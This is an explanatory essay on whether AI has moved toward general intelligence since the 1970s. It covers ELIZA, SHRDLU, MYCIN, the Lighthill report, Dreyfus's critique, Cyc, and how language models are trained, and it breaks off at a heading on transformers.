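# Has artificial intelligence come closer to general intelligence since the 1970s, or does it only imitate it?

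## What does it mean to say that AI has not advanced but only imitates?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s without agreeing on how far they have come. In a speech at Boston University, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (Wired News, 2003) reported the remark in May 2003, along with his complaint that researchers had given up on building a fully autonomous, thinking machine. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). AGI usually means a machine with roughly the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence.

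### What Minsky meant

Minsky accepted that programs had kept improving. In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense* he recalled an early student program that did calculus well enough for an A at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its successors became better at calculus than any human. But by 1980, he said, the field had thousands of such programs, each good at one specialised kind of problem, and none could do what a typical five-year-old does. The standard example is the expert system, which appeared in the 1970s, spread in the 1980s, and held a specialist's knowledge of one domain, mainly as if–then rules. John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, called such programs "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* because, though often impressive inside their domain, they lacked an ordinary person's common sense and failed outside their scope.

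Minsky (2000), in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, attributed the narrowness of programs to the way people wrote them. A programmer looked for the best ways to represent a problem and the knowledge it required, and the best procedure for solving problems of that kind. Each step is sensible, but the resulting program solves only that kind of problem. The next kind needs a new representation and a new procedure, so little carries over, and Minsky wrote that computers were "always starting from scratch". A program with a single method also has no alternative when that method fails, whereas a person tries another approach or changes the subject.

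The programs never gathered common sense, by which Minsky meant the ordinary knowledge that people use without noticing. A child knows that a string can pull an object but not push it, and that people are annoyed when someone steals their string. In another of Minsky's examples, Jack needs money, shakes his piggy bank, and is disappointed when it makes no sound. Any reader understands, without being told, that the bank is empty. Minsky estimated that a person knows millions of such things. He considered having a program collect them all from the Web, but objected that many are so obvious that nobody has ever written them down, and that a machine cannot learn a thing until it has a suitable way to represent it. Both objections matter more now than when he made them, because today's leading systems learned largely from text collected from the Web.

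Minsky was just as critical of the rival methods of his day. In *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, Minsky, Singh and Sloman complained that most researchers had each developed a technique that handled one class of problem but did poorly at almost everything else. In a 2007 interview with *Discover*, Minsky included neural networks, from which current systems descend, among the approaches making little progress. He added that no machine could answer questions about the stories in a first-grade reading book.

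### Two questions in one dispute

All of this concerns what programs can do, and over how wide a range. In his 2000 article, Minsky described the view that machines are unable to understand, labelled it "vitalist", and rejected it. He argued that computers lacked common sense only because people had learned only certain ways to program them.

Someone who says today that AI "only imitates" may agree with Minsky that machines can do too little, or may mean that nothing they do amounts to understanding, however capable they are. These are separate claims, and a person can consistently believe that AI has become far more capable without understanding anything. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) described a heated debate among researchers about whether such models understand.

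In a 2026 exchange in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and three colleagues argued that current systems already have general intelligence, since they show the flexible competence that people accept as evidence of it in one another. Johnson summarised their case for the university. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that the comparison is unfair because we have no complete account of how human minds produce behaviour, whereas we built these systems and know that they work by statistical prediction of text. He thinks that mechanism is enough to explain what they do, without assuming that they understand anything. Vannacci doesn't dispute how the systems behave, so he and Chen could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the scores are evidence of general intelligence.

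This reply depends largely on what it takes to know a mechanism. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers understand the hardware and arithmetic of these systems very well, yet cannot predict from the design, training goal and data which abilities will appear. Vannacci grants that the systems' internal complexity makes their outputs hard to trace, but does not think this matters. It seems to matter if the question is whether the procedure a system has learned resembles understanding, because knowing how engineers trained the system does not reveal that procedure.

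Part of the second question can be tested by asking about *functional understanding*, the ability to use information correctly across varied tasks, whether or not the system experiences anything. Under this definition, evidence of broad capability is also evidence of understanding. Critics who think understanding requires something more, such as experience or a connection between words and things, will not accept the definition.

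### Four meanings of "only imitates"

The sceptics' best-known slogan is "stochastic parrot", a name for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that the phrase began as shorthand for a wider critique that also covered the systems' scale, the origin of their data and the harm their text might do. People now use it as a general account of what the systems are, and they can mean at least four different accusations by it. Minsky's piggy bank example helps to separate them. Suppose a program, asked why Jack was disappointed, answers that the bank was empty.

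The answer may come from a surface trick. The program may simply produce "empty" whenever "piggy bank" and "disappointed" occur together. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut* because it gives right answers on a test without the ability that the test is meant to measure. They can expose a shortcut by keeping the cue and changing the correct answer. For example, if Jack shakes the bank hoping to find it empty, and is disappointed when it rattles, a program that relies on the cue will still answer "empty".

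A program might instead have **stored answers**, like a student who has memorized the answer key before the exam. Minsky's story and its explanation have been in print for decades, so both may well be in the training data of a system trained on a large part of the Web. Researchers call the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data *contamination*. To detect it, they search the training data or write new questions after the training has ended. Lin holds that models do reproduce some passages word for word but are not tables of ready-made replies, so it makes sense to check whether a particular output closely matches a text in the training data.

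The third accusation is that the system has **learned patterns that fail away from the training examples**. New questions alone can't rule this out. Someone who has only ever driven in one town, in dry weather, can manage unfamiliar streets there, which memory of particular routes can't explain, but the same driver's habits become dangerous on an icy mountain road. Success on cases that differ from the training examples is called *generalisation*. It comes in degrees, so the useful evidence is how quickly performance drops as the cases become less familiar. A tester could make the piggy bank question less familiar by adding that Jack saves only banknotes, then asking whether the silence should worry him.

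The last accusation is **right behaviour with no grasp of meaning**. A taxpayer can follow the instructions on a form line by line and reach the right sum without knowing what any line is for. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes, and disagrees with, two critics of the industry, Bender and Hanna, who say that language models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". A few questions about the purpose of the form would expose the taxpayer's ignorance, but the accusation in its pure form supposes a system that could handle those questions too, along with every variation on Jack and his bank.

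The charge that AI produces behaviour without meaning differs in kind from the other accusations. Surface tricks, stored answers and fragile patterns all limit what a system can do, so good enough tests should reveal them as failures. No test score can refute the charge of behaviour without meaning, because those who make it already accept the score. An argument about what understanding consists of could support or weaken the charge, perhaps combined with an examination of what happens inside the system. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that such examinations make the picture of mere imitation increasingly hard to defend, but only when combined with a theory of understanding.

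### The systems in dispute

A *narrow system* does one kind of task well but cannot apply that skill to others. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that breadth is separate from level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. According to Musser, AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that Huang did not say which definition he meant.

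A *large language model* is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Earlier neural networks usually learned a single task, such as translation, from examples that people had labelled by hand. A language model needs no labels, because the text shows which word came next. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the model makes a prediction. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words; one common method divides "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers that can encode its possible meanings, then adjusts each list based on the other tokens. For example, the list for "bat" may lose its features related to animals if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every token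 that could come next.

Training compares those probabilities with the token that followed. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the probability was one half, the penalty is about 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, about 4.6. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and this repeats over an enormous body of text. The lists of numbers take shape during training, without anyone designing them by hand, which partly answers Minsky's objection that people must supply a suitable representation before a machine can learn.

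After this first stage, the model can continue texts, but it is not yet an assistant. Developers next train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then have people rate its outputs and use the ratings as a reward that makes the preferred kinds of response more likely. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter on top. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model does not keep learning from its conversations, although the product around it may save notes and show them to the model later.

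Lin thinks the phrase "just autocomplete" accurately describes the goal of the first stage but is misleading about the finished system. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, goes further and argues that predicting text is a special task because doing it well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. A model that has to continue the sentence "Jack shook his piggy bank, heard nothing, and realised that it was" will do better if it has some representation of coins and the noise they make, but it will also do well if it has stored the sentence. The training goal rewards both equally, so we cannot tell from the goal alone which of them a model has learned.

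Two further developments matter for current systems. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained, by trial and reward, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Keller and Eisenmann report that these steps improve results on various tasks involving logic and relations. An *agent* is a model that software runs in a loop. The software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as a search or a database query, carries them out, and adds the results to the text from which the model predicts its next output. Each turn of the loop is still next-token prediction, but the system can pursue a task over many steps. The software around the model, often called a *harness*, controls what input the model receives, what it can look up again and what it can do, so the same model may perform quite differently in different harnesses.

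To compare systems, researchers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Keller and Eisenmann recount that BERT, an early language model, and its successors scored close to 100% on two benchmarks of question answering and language comprehension much sooner than expected. Researchers replaced these with harder ones, and newer models soon mastered those as well. Models can now answer questions about a short written passage, which is more or less what Minsky said in 2007 no machine could do with a first-grade story, so his statement is out of date as a description of what machines can do.

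Low scores can understate a system's ability, just as high scores can overstate it in the ways described above. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child who can tell that another person holds a false belief may still fail a test of this ability because the wording confuses her. Similarly, a model that has had only the first stage of training may fail to reply in the required format even though it gives the correct ending of a story a higher probability than the wrong one. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the habit of dismissing an ability because it does not appear in a recognisably human form. Comparisons can also be uneven because human participants sometimes get instructions and a few practice trials,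 while the model gets only the question.

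## What could the programs of the 1970s do, and why did they stall?

Minsky complained that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s. Among the programs of that period, ELIZA (1966) held typed conversations, SHRDLU (1970) carried out orders about toy blocks, and MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built during the 1970s, recommended antibiotics. Their creators described them in enough detail that a reader can follow an input through to the output. Only ELIZA really fits the label "imitation of intelligence", though people have applied it to all three.

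### ELIZA's replies

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to show how simple a program could be and still hold a convincing conversation. His program, ELIZA, works from a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached to each (Weizenbaum, 1966). A *decomposition rule* is a template that cuts a sentence into numbered pieces, and a *reassembly rule* builds a reply from some of those pieces and a stock phrase.

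Weizenbaum traced the sentence "You are very helpful" through ELIZA. The program scans the words from left to right, finds the keyword "you", and swaps it for "I", which gives "I are very helpful". It then tries the templates listed under that keyword. One requires the words "I remind you of", so it doesn't match. The next accepts any words, then "I are", then any words. This one matches and splits the sentence into an empty piece, "I", "are" and "very helpful". Its reassembly rule is "What makes you think I am" followed by the fourth piece, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the same template matches, ELIZA uses another reply from the template's list, so it doesn't repeat itself at once.

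This procedure doesn't use the meaning of "very helpful", so "You are very Tuesday" would produce an equally fluent reply. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords. When a sentence contained none of them, the program usually replied with a remark such as "Please go on".

When no keyword matched, ELIZA could also return to something the user had said earlier, and this produced the most impressive moment in Weizenbaum's sample conversation, an apparent insight into the user's life. Early on, a woman says "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had stored a rewritten copy of the earlier sentence because it contained "my", and it printed the copy because "Bullies" matched no keyword.

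Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption, along with the background knowledge and insight that the therapist seems to have. It was very hard to convince some users that ELIZA was not human.

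Weizenbaum didn't think this showed understanding. He thought the crucial test was whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and ELIZA discarded nearly all of its input. He allowed that a script contains a little knowledge of people. For example, the rule that answers "Everybody hates me" by asking about someone in particular is based on a guess about what people mean by "everybody". A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), he argued that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines can have absolute understanding. Even by that looser standard, ELIZA understood enough only for conversations in which its answers had no consequences.

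### SHRDLU and its blocks

Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, thought programs like ELIZA broke down because they had no knowledge of the subject. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) described a system, later known as SHRDLU, with a great deal of knowledge about a very small subject. It controlled a simulated hand above a simulated table holding a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids.

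The first command in his sample session was "Pick up a big red block". The parser, a set of programs that each handle one kind of phrase, starts with the first word. "Pick" is a verb, and a sentence that opens with a bare verb is probably a command. The dictionary lists "pick" as a verb that can take a particle. The next word is "up", and "pick up" has its own entry as a verb that takes one object. The noun phrase program then reads "a" as a singular determiner, "big" and "red" as adjectives, and "block" as a noun. It checks that the determiner and noun agree in number and that the sentence has ended with nothing missing.

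Other programs check along the way that each phrase makes sense in the world of the blocks. They turn the command into the goal of grasping an object that is a block, red and big, and then raising the hand. Winograd wrote the procedures for reaching such goals in a planning language called PLANNER. The grasping procedure checks that the hand can move the object and isn't already holding something else. It must then remove a green block standing on the red one, so the program looks for a large enough space on the table. Moving the green block there requires grasping it, so the grasping procedure calls itself. The hand moves only when the plan is complete. If an early choice causes trouble later, for example because the green block would end up in the way, PLANNER goes back to that choice and tries another.

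SHRDLU kept a record of its larger goals, so it could explain its actions. When Winograd asked why it had moved a small pyramid and kept asking why, it traced its goals back to "because you asked me to". The word "steeple" wasn't in its vocabulary, but after Winograd defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it built one. By the functional definition of understanding, there is a fair case that SHRDLU understood its blocks. Unlike the case for ELIZA, it still holds once we know how the program works, because SHRDLU used a model of the blocks to produce its answers.

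SHRDLU's model of its world was very limited, though. When Winograd asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program replied that it didn't know, because it had found no example in the scene and could not easily work out the answer from its procedures. When he told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. A child knows that nothing will balance on a pyramid's point, but SHRDLU's record of the scene held sizes, shapes, colours and locations, and nothing about balance. Its vocabulary was about 200 words, and it could not have handled a sentence in Winograd's own preface in which the meaning of "they" depends on how city councillors behave.

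Even inside the blocks world, the published session gives a flattering picture. In a 1991 oral-history interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd recalled that he had worked through the dialogue line by line. He said that a question close to one in the dialogue would probably have succeeded, but that he had never tried to make a program a stranger could use, because people wanted a demonstration. The session is therefore good evidence of what the mechanism could do, but not of how often it would do it.

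### MYCIN's rules

Doctors often have to treat a severe infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN to advise them, using about 500 rules taken from specialists. *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1975) gives a typical rule: if the organism is gram-positive (it keeps a certain violet stain), is spherical, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, with a value of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

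The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could be used to identify one, then checked their conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor. Suppose the doctor is certain about the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure about the chains. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a separate rule supports streptococcus at 0.4, MYCIN adds 0.4 of the gap between 0.56 and 1, and the total becomes 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74.

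*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan, Wraith and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis. It compared ten prescriptions for each patient: those of MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them. They rated MYCIN's acceptable in 65% of their judgements, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism.

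This is a strong result for a program of that date, and because the judging was blind, the judges could not give the program undue credit as ELIZA's users had. However, ten cases of one disease are a small sample, and the gap between MYCIN and the best faculty member was two judgements out of eighty. Scores were also low overall, since the judges found fault with more than a third of everyone's prescriptions. A person also had to examine the patient and type in the findings. Doctors at Stanford never adopted the program for routine care.

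John McCarthy's essay calling such programs brittle used MYCIN to show how little they contained beyond their rules. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration from the cholera long before then. MYCIN contained information about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but nothing to represent the possibility that a patient might die during treatment.

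### Why the programs did not grow

A natural plan was to start with blocks and then add more of the world. Brooks recalls in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that researchers chose blocks because the tools of the time allowed progress there on problems that would matter for human-level intelligence. An early thesis on computer vision had shown that a program could recover the edges of real wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene, so it seemed safe to leave perception for later and give programs a description of the scene.

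One obstacle was the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Three different blocks on a table can be arranged in 13 ways, ignoring where each pile stands: 6 with all three in one pile, 6 with a pile of two and one block left over, and 1 with all three separate. Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, and twenty have about 3.3 × 10²⁰. A computer that examined a million arrangements a second would need about a minute for ten blocks and about ten million years for twenty. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only two more blocks in the same time.

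Sensible programs avoided this kind of search. SHRDLU didn't have to look through millions of arrangements, because Winograd had built in the advice to clear the top of an object before grasping it. Researchers call advice that narrows a search a *heuristic*, and they hoped to find heuristics that worked for any problem. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s, compared the current situation with the goal and applied whatever method reduced the difference. In *Why People Think Computers Can’t*, Minsky compared its search to climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upwards. The climber makes progress but may end up on a small peak, and would then have to go down before reaching the summit.

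Advice about a particular subject worked far better, so researchers responded to the combinatorial explosion by writing such advice by hand, which kept their programs narrow. MYCIN's 500 or so rules took several years of work with specialists. Minsky thought that a person knows millions of everyday things. At, say, a hundred rules a year, a single team would need ten thousand years to enter a million. More teams could share the work, but rules can affect each other, so each new rule has to be checked against more old ones. If two of MYCIN's rules rest on the same observation, for example, the program counts that observation twice and its arithmetic goes wrong. Programs that gathered their own knowledge would have avoided the problem, but in 1982 Minsky wrote that researchers were only beginning to make programs that could learn and reason by analogy.

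The brittleness that McCarthy described follows from how these programs were built. A programmer decides in advance which objects, properties and relations exist, and the program can't notice when a situation calls for one that is missing. Winograd himself came to think that adding more rules would not fix this. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) argued that a program stays confined to the description its programmer gave it, whereas people can step back when their way of seeing a situation breaks down and find another. They concluded that it was misleading to say such programs understand language. SHRDLU's failures alone don't support a conclusion this strong. They show that SHRDLU could not extend its model, but showing that no program could requires a further argument.

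### The Lighthill report and its critics

In Britain, AI lost much of its standing because of doubts about its progress. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. He spent two months on it. The Council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which became the best-known criticism of AI from that decade.

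Lighthill divided the field into three categories. He approved, with reservations, of advanced automation (category A) and computer models of the brain and nervous system (category C). He criticised category B, the general work on robots, language and problem solving that was supposed to connect the other two. He thought it had failed, and that a main cause was researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Programs did well only where programmers had put in a large amount of human knowledge about the specific problem. The best chess programs had reached the level of an experienced club player, but he credited this mainly to the people who had devised the formula for scoring positions, with the machine contributing speed and reliability.

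SHRDLU was the obvious counterexample, and Lighthill added a postscript about it. He admired the thesis describing the program but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for slow conversation about a table top. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider subject.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that the B should stand for basic research. He argued that this research had its own scientific aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and what principles they share. McCarthy made a similar objection in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He argued that researchers can study the structure of a problem apart from brains and products, since playing chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the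 player is made of neurons or transistors. He added that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it.

They also disagreed about what counted as a fair comparison. Lighthill pointed to automatic aircraft landing systems, which conventional engineers had made safer than human pilots. McCarthy answered that those systems had radio signals and a clear, straight runway. He said that landing on an unprepared dirt strip would require AI, because the machine would first have to tell the strip from a road, and there might be cows on it. He was surely right, but he had no such machine to show, and his example tends to support Lighthill's observation that success came where people had simplified the problem beforehand.

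McCarthy conceded that the field had been only moderately successful. He also complained of what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. He had bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978, and lost that year when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program of the day.

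The overview published with the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and their funding body. Lighthill's account of the programs of 1972 holds up well. His forecast concerned the methods he could see, in which people wrote down the knowledge, and he gave little weight to the possibility that a machine might learn most of it. He had some reason for this, since the learning programs for speech that he knew of could handle little more than the ten digits.

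### Names and forecasts

Researchers had raised expectations that their programs could not meet, partly through the names they gave programs and procedures. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at MIT, criticized this habit in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He warned that a programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program is supposed to demonstrate. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it performed some part of understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver would have caused less excitement if it had been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

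SHRDLU shows how the test works. Winograd gave it a relation called "#LIKE" between a person or robot and an object, with a rule that the robot likes everything. If the relation had a meaningless name, an observer would see only a rule that returns "yes" for every object and would not suspect a preference. The purpose of the grasping procedure would be much easier to recognize after renaming, because an observer could work it out from the procedure's effects on the blocks. McDermott's warning is that the programmer's labels are no reason to believe a program understands, which leaves open whether it does.

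The forecasts did more damage. In November 1970, *Life* magazine printed Brad Darrach's article *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, about a wheeled robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him, so the remark is poor evidence of what he believed.

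Other forecasts from the period were also bold. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes Minsky's 1967 statement that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", and Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Lighthill reported that respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge could arrive in the 1980s.

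### Dreyfus and the climb to the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought such forecasts rested on a mistake about the mind. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attributed four assumptions to AI researchers: that the brain works like a digital computer, that the mind processes information according to formal rules, that people can state all knowledge formally, and that the world consists of separate facts that keep their meaning in any context. He rejected all four, and his case against rules bears most directly on SHRDLU and MYCIN.

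A rule applies only in some circumstances. If a second rule specifies those circumstances, somebody has to know when the second rule applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation, and their bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out as relevant. A doctor treating cholera doesn't consult a rule to know that the patient must survive until the end of the treatment. On this view, nobody could have supplied the knowledge MYCIN lacked by writing more rules.

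His other argument concerns progress. He had already remarked in 1965 that, by the standard researchers used, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he developed the point under a name borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The *first-step fallacy* is to infer from success on a small or easy part of a problem that more of the same will solve the whole. The inference is invalid because an obstacle may lie beyond the part already solved, just as the climber gets closer to the moon but can go no higher than the top of the tree.

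Strictly, the fallacy concerns only what early success proves. Pointing it out doesn't show that the goal is out of reach or that the first step was in the wrong direction, since every successful project also had a first step. Someone who accuses a particular project of the fallacy still has to explain what will stop its progress. For the programs of the 1970s there was a good explanation, because each time researchers widened the subject, they had to write new knowledge by hand and the program had to search through more possibilities.

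Evidence against the accusation would have to come from results between the first step and the goal. If one method kept working on broader and less familiar tasks without people rebuilding it for each one, a forecast based on that record would have more than the first step to support it. The forecast could still be wrong, as any extrapolation can. Higher scores on the original task would not help, because they only show improvement on that task.

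A program of explicit, hand-written rules that coped with open-ended everyday situations would refute Dreyfus's claim about rules. None of the programs of the 1970s came close. A machine that got its common sense in some other way would not refute that claim, but it would refute his broader statement of 2012 that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI at all.

Dreyfus's own record shows that sceptics can make a similar mistake. In 1965 he emphasised how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. He protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said that a computer could not play well. That defence is fair, but it means that the weakness of the early programs was no better a guide to what later ones could do than their first successes had been.

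## What has changed since then besides faster computers?

Computers have become much faster since SHRDLU was written. The PDP-10, a laboratory machine of that time, carried out a few hundred thousand instructions a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 for training neural networks, performs about a thousand trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. That makes it at least a billion times faster, although an instruction and an operation are not quite the same unit.

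Faster computers alone would not have fixed the old programs' problems. In the time a computer took to search every arrangement of ten blocks, one a billion times faster could search every arrangement of only seventeen. A faster MYCIN would still have contained nothing about patients dying during treatment. Programs needed such knowledge, so researchers tried writing it down on a much larger scale and tried having machines learn it.

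### Common sense written by hand

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began the Cyc project in July 1984 to give a computer the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. His staff entered it as statements in a formal language. One statement is that every chordate, the group of animals that includes all vertebrates, has a female animal as its mother. A separate program, the inference engine, draws conclusions from these statements. Given that Rex is a dog and that dogs are chordates, it can derive that Rex has a mother, even though nobody entered that fact. Everyday beliefs contradict one another, so the team divided the statements into "microtheories", each of which had to be consistent only within itself. A microtheory about novels could include vampires even though one about biology did not.

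Cyc held about a million hand-written statements by 1994 and about 24.5 million by 2017. By 2002 it had taken 600 person-years of work and $60 million. Minsky helped start a similar project at MIT in 1999, which collected more than a million facts in English from over 15,000 volunteers on the Web.

Cyc reached roughly the number of everyday facts that Minsky thought a person knows, if each of its statements counts as one fact. It had some uses, such as helping medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic query their records, but it could not interpret everyday situations in general. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called it a "catastrophic failure" because it needed endless data and could not develop on its own. That is harsh for a system that people put to use, but Cyc is still good evidence that the approach of the 1970s needed more than a larger staff.

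Language models learn facts of the same kind from text. Minsky objected that the most obvious facts never appear in print, and hardly anyone does write that you can't push a sled with a string. But people often write about pulling things with strings and almost never about pushing things with them. A model predicts the next word better if it treats the two differently, so it can learn a fact that writers take for granted. The method is imperfect because writers also tend to mention what is unusual, such as a sheep's color when it is black rather than white.

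In Winograd's sentence about city councillors, a reader needs common sense to tell whom "they" refers to. The sentence later inspired WinoGrande, a benchmark of thousands of such puzzles. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model to the scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Their figures imply WinoGrande scores of about 83% for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 93% for GPT-5 (2025), where guessing would give 50%. Models may have scored higher by exploiting superficial patterns or by having seen the puzzles in training, but SHRDLU could not have attempted them.

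Hand-written knowledge still has one advantage, which is that a person can read a statement in Cyc, correct it, and trace a conclusion back to it, whereas a language model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that developers of language models could learn from Cyc how to make their models more trustworthy.

### The arithmetic of prediction

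Researchers measure how well a language model predicts a text by averaging its training penalty over all the tokens. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.4 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.1 after "I really like", the penalties are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, which average 2.07. Researchers call this average the *cross-entropy loss*, or log-perplexity.

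Raising e, about 2.718, to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, here 7.9. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about eight equally likely words. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.84 and the perplexity to 6.3.

Better prediction also lets a computer store text in less space, by giving short codes to words the model rates as likely. A loss of 2.07 corresponds to about three binary digits per token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same task, and thinks that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that this training produces. His account helps explain why one training goal could yield many abilities, since almost any regularity in the world that affects what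 people write can help to predict it.

### Passing the error back

Once training has measured the error, it has to determine which weights to change and in which direction. For example, a network with only two weights in sequence might multiply its input, 1, by the first weight, 2, and the result by the second weight, −0.5, for a score of −1. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into a probability of 0.27 that the next word is "chocolate". The next word is "chocolate", so the penalty is 1.31.

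The correction starts at the end of the network. With this formula, a small increase in the score lowers the penalty by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 times that increase. The second weight multiplies a 2, so a small increase in that weight lowers the penalty by 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 times the increase. The first weight affects the score only through the second weight, which is −0.5, so the corresponding figure for the first weight is 0.73 × −0.5 = −0.37. This is negative because increasing the first weight would raise the penalty, so that weight should go down. If the computer adds a tenth of each figure to its weight, the first weight becomes 1.96 and the second becomes −0.35. The probability of "chocolate" rises to 0.33 and the penalty falls to 1.10.

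This procedure is called *backpropagation*. The computer works out the figures for each layer from those of the layer after it, so a single backward pass covers every weight. That pass takes only a few times as much computation as the prediction itself, whereas changing the weights one at a time to measure their effects would take billions of separate runs.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published the underlying method in 1970 as a way of analysing rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed a related method for training models in his 1974 thesis at Harvard. Few AI researchers took it up until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way formed useful internal representations. One of the central ideas behind current AI therefore dates from the 1970s, the decade in which, according to Minsky, the field became brain-dead.

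### What the transformer added

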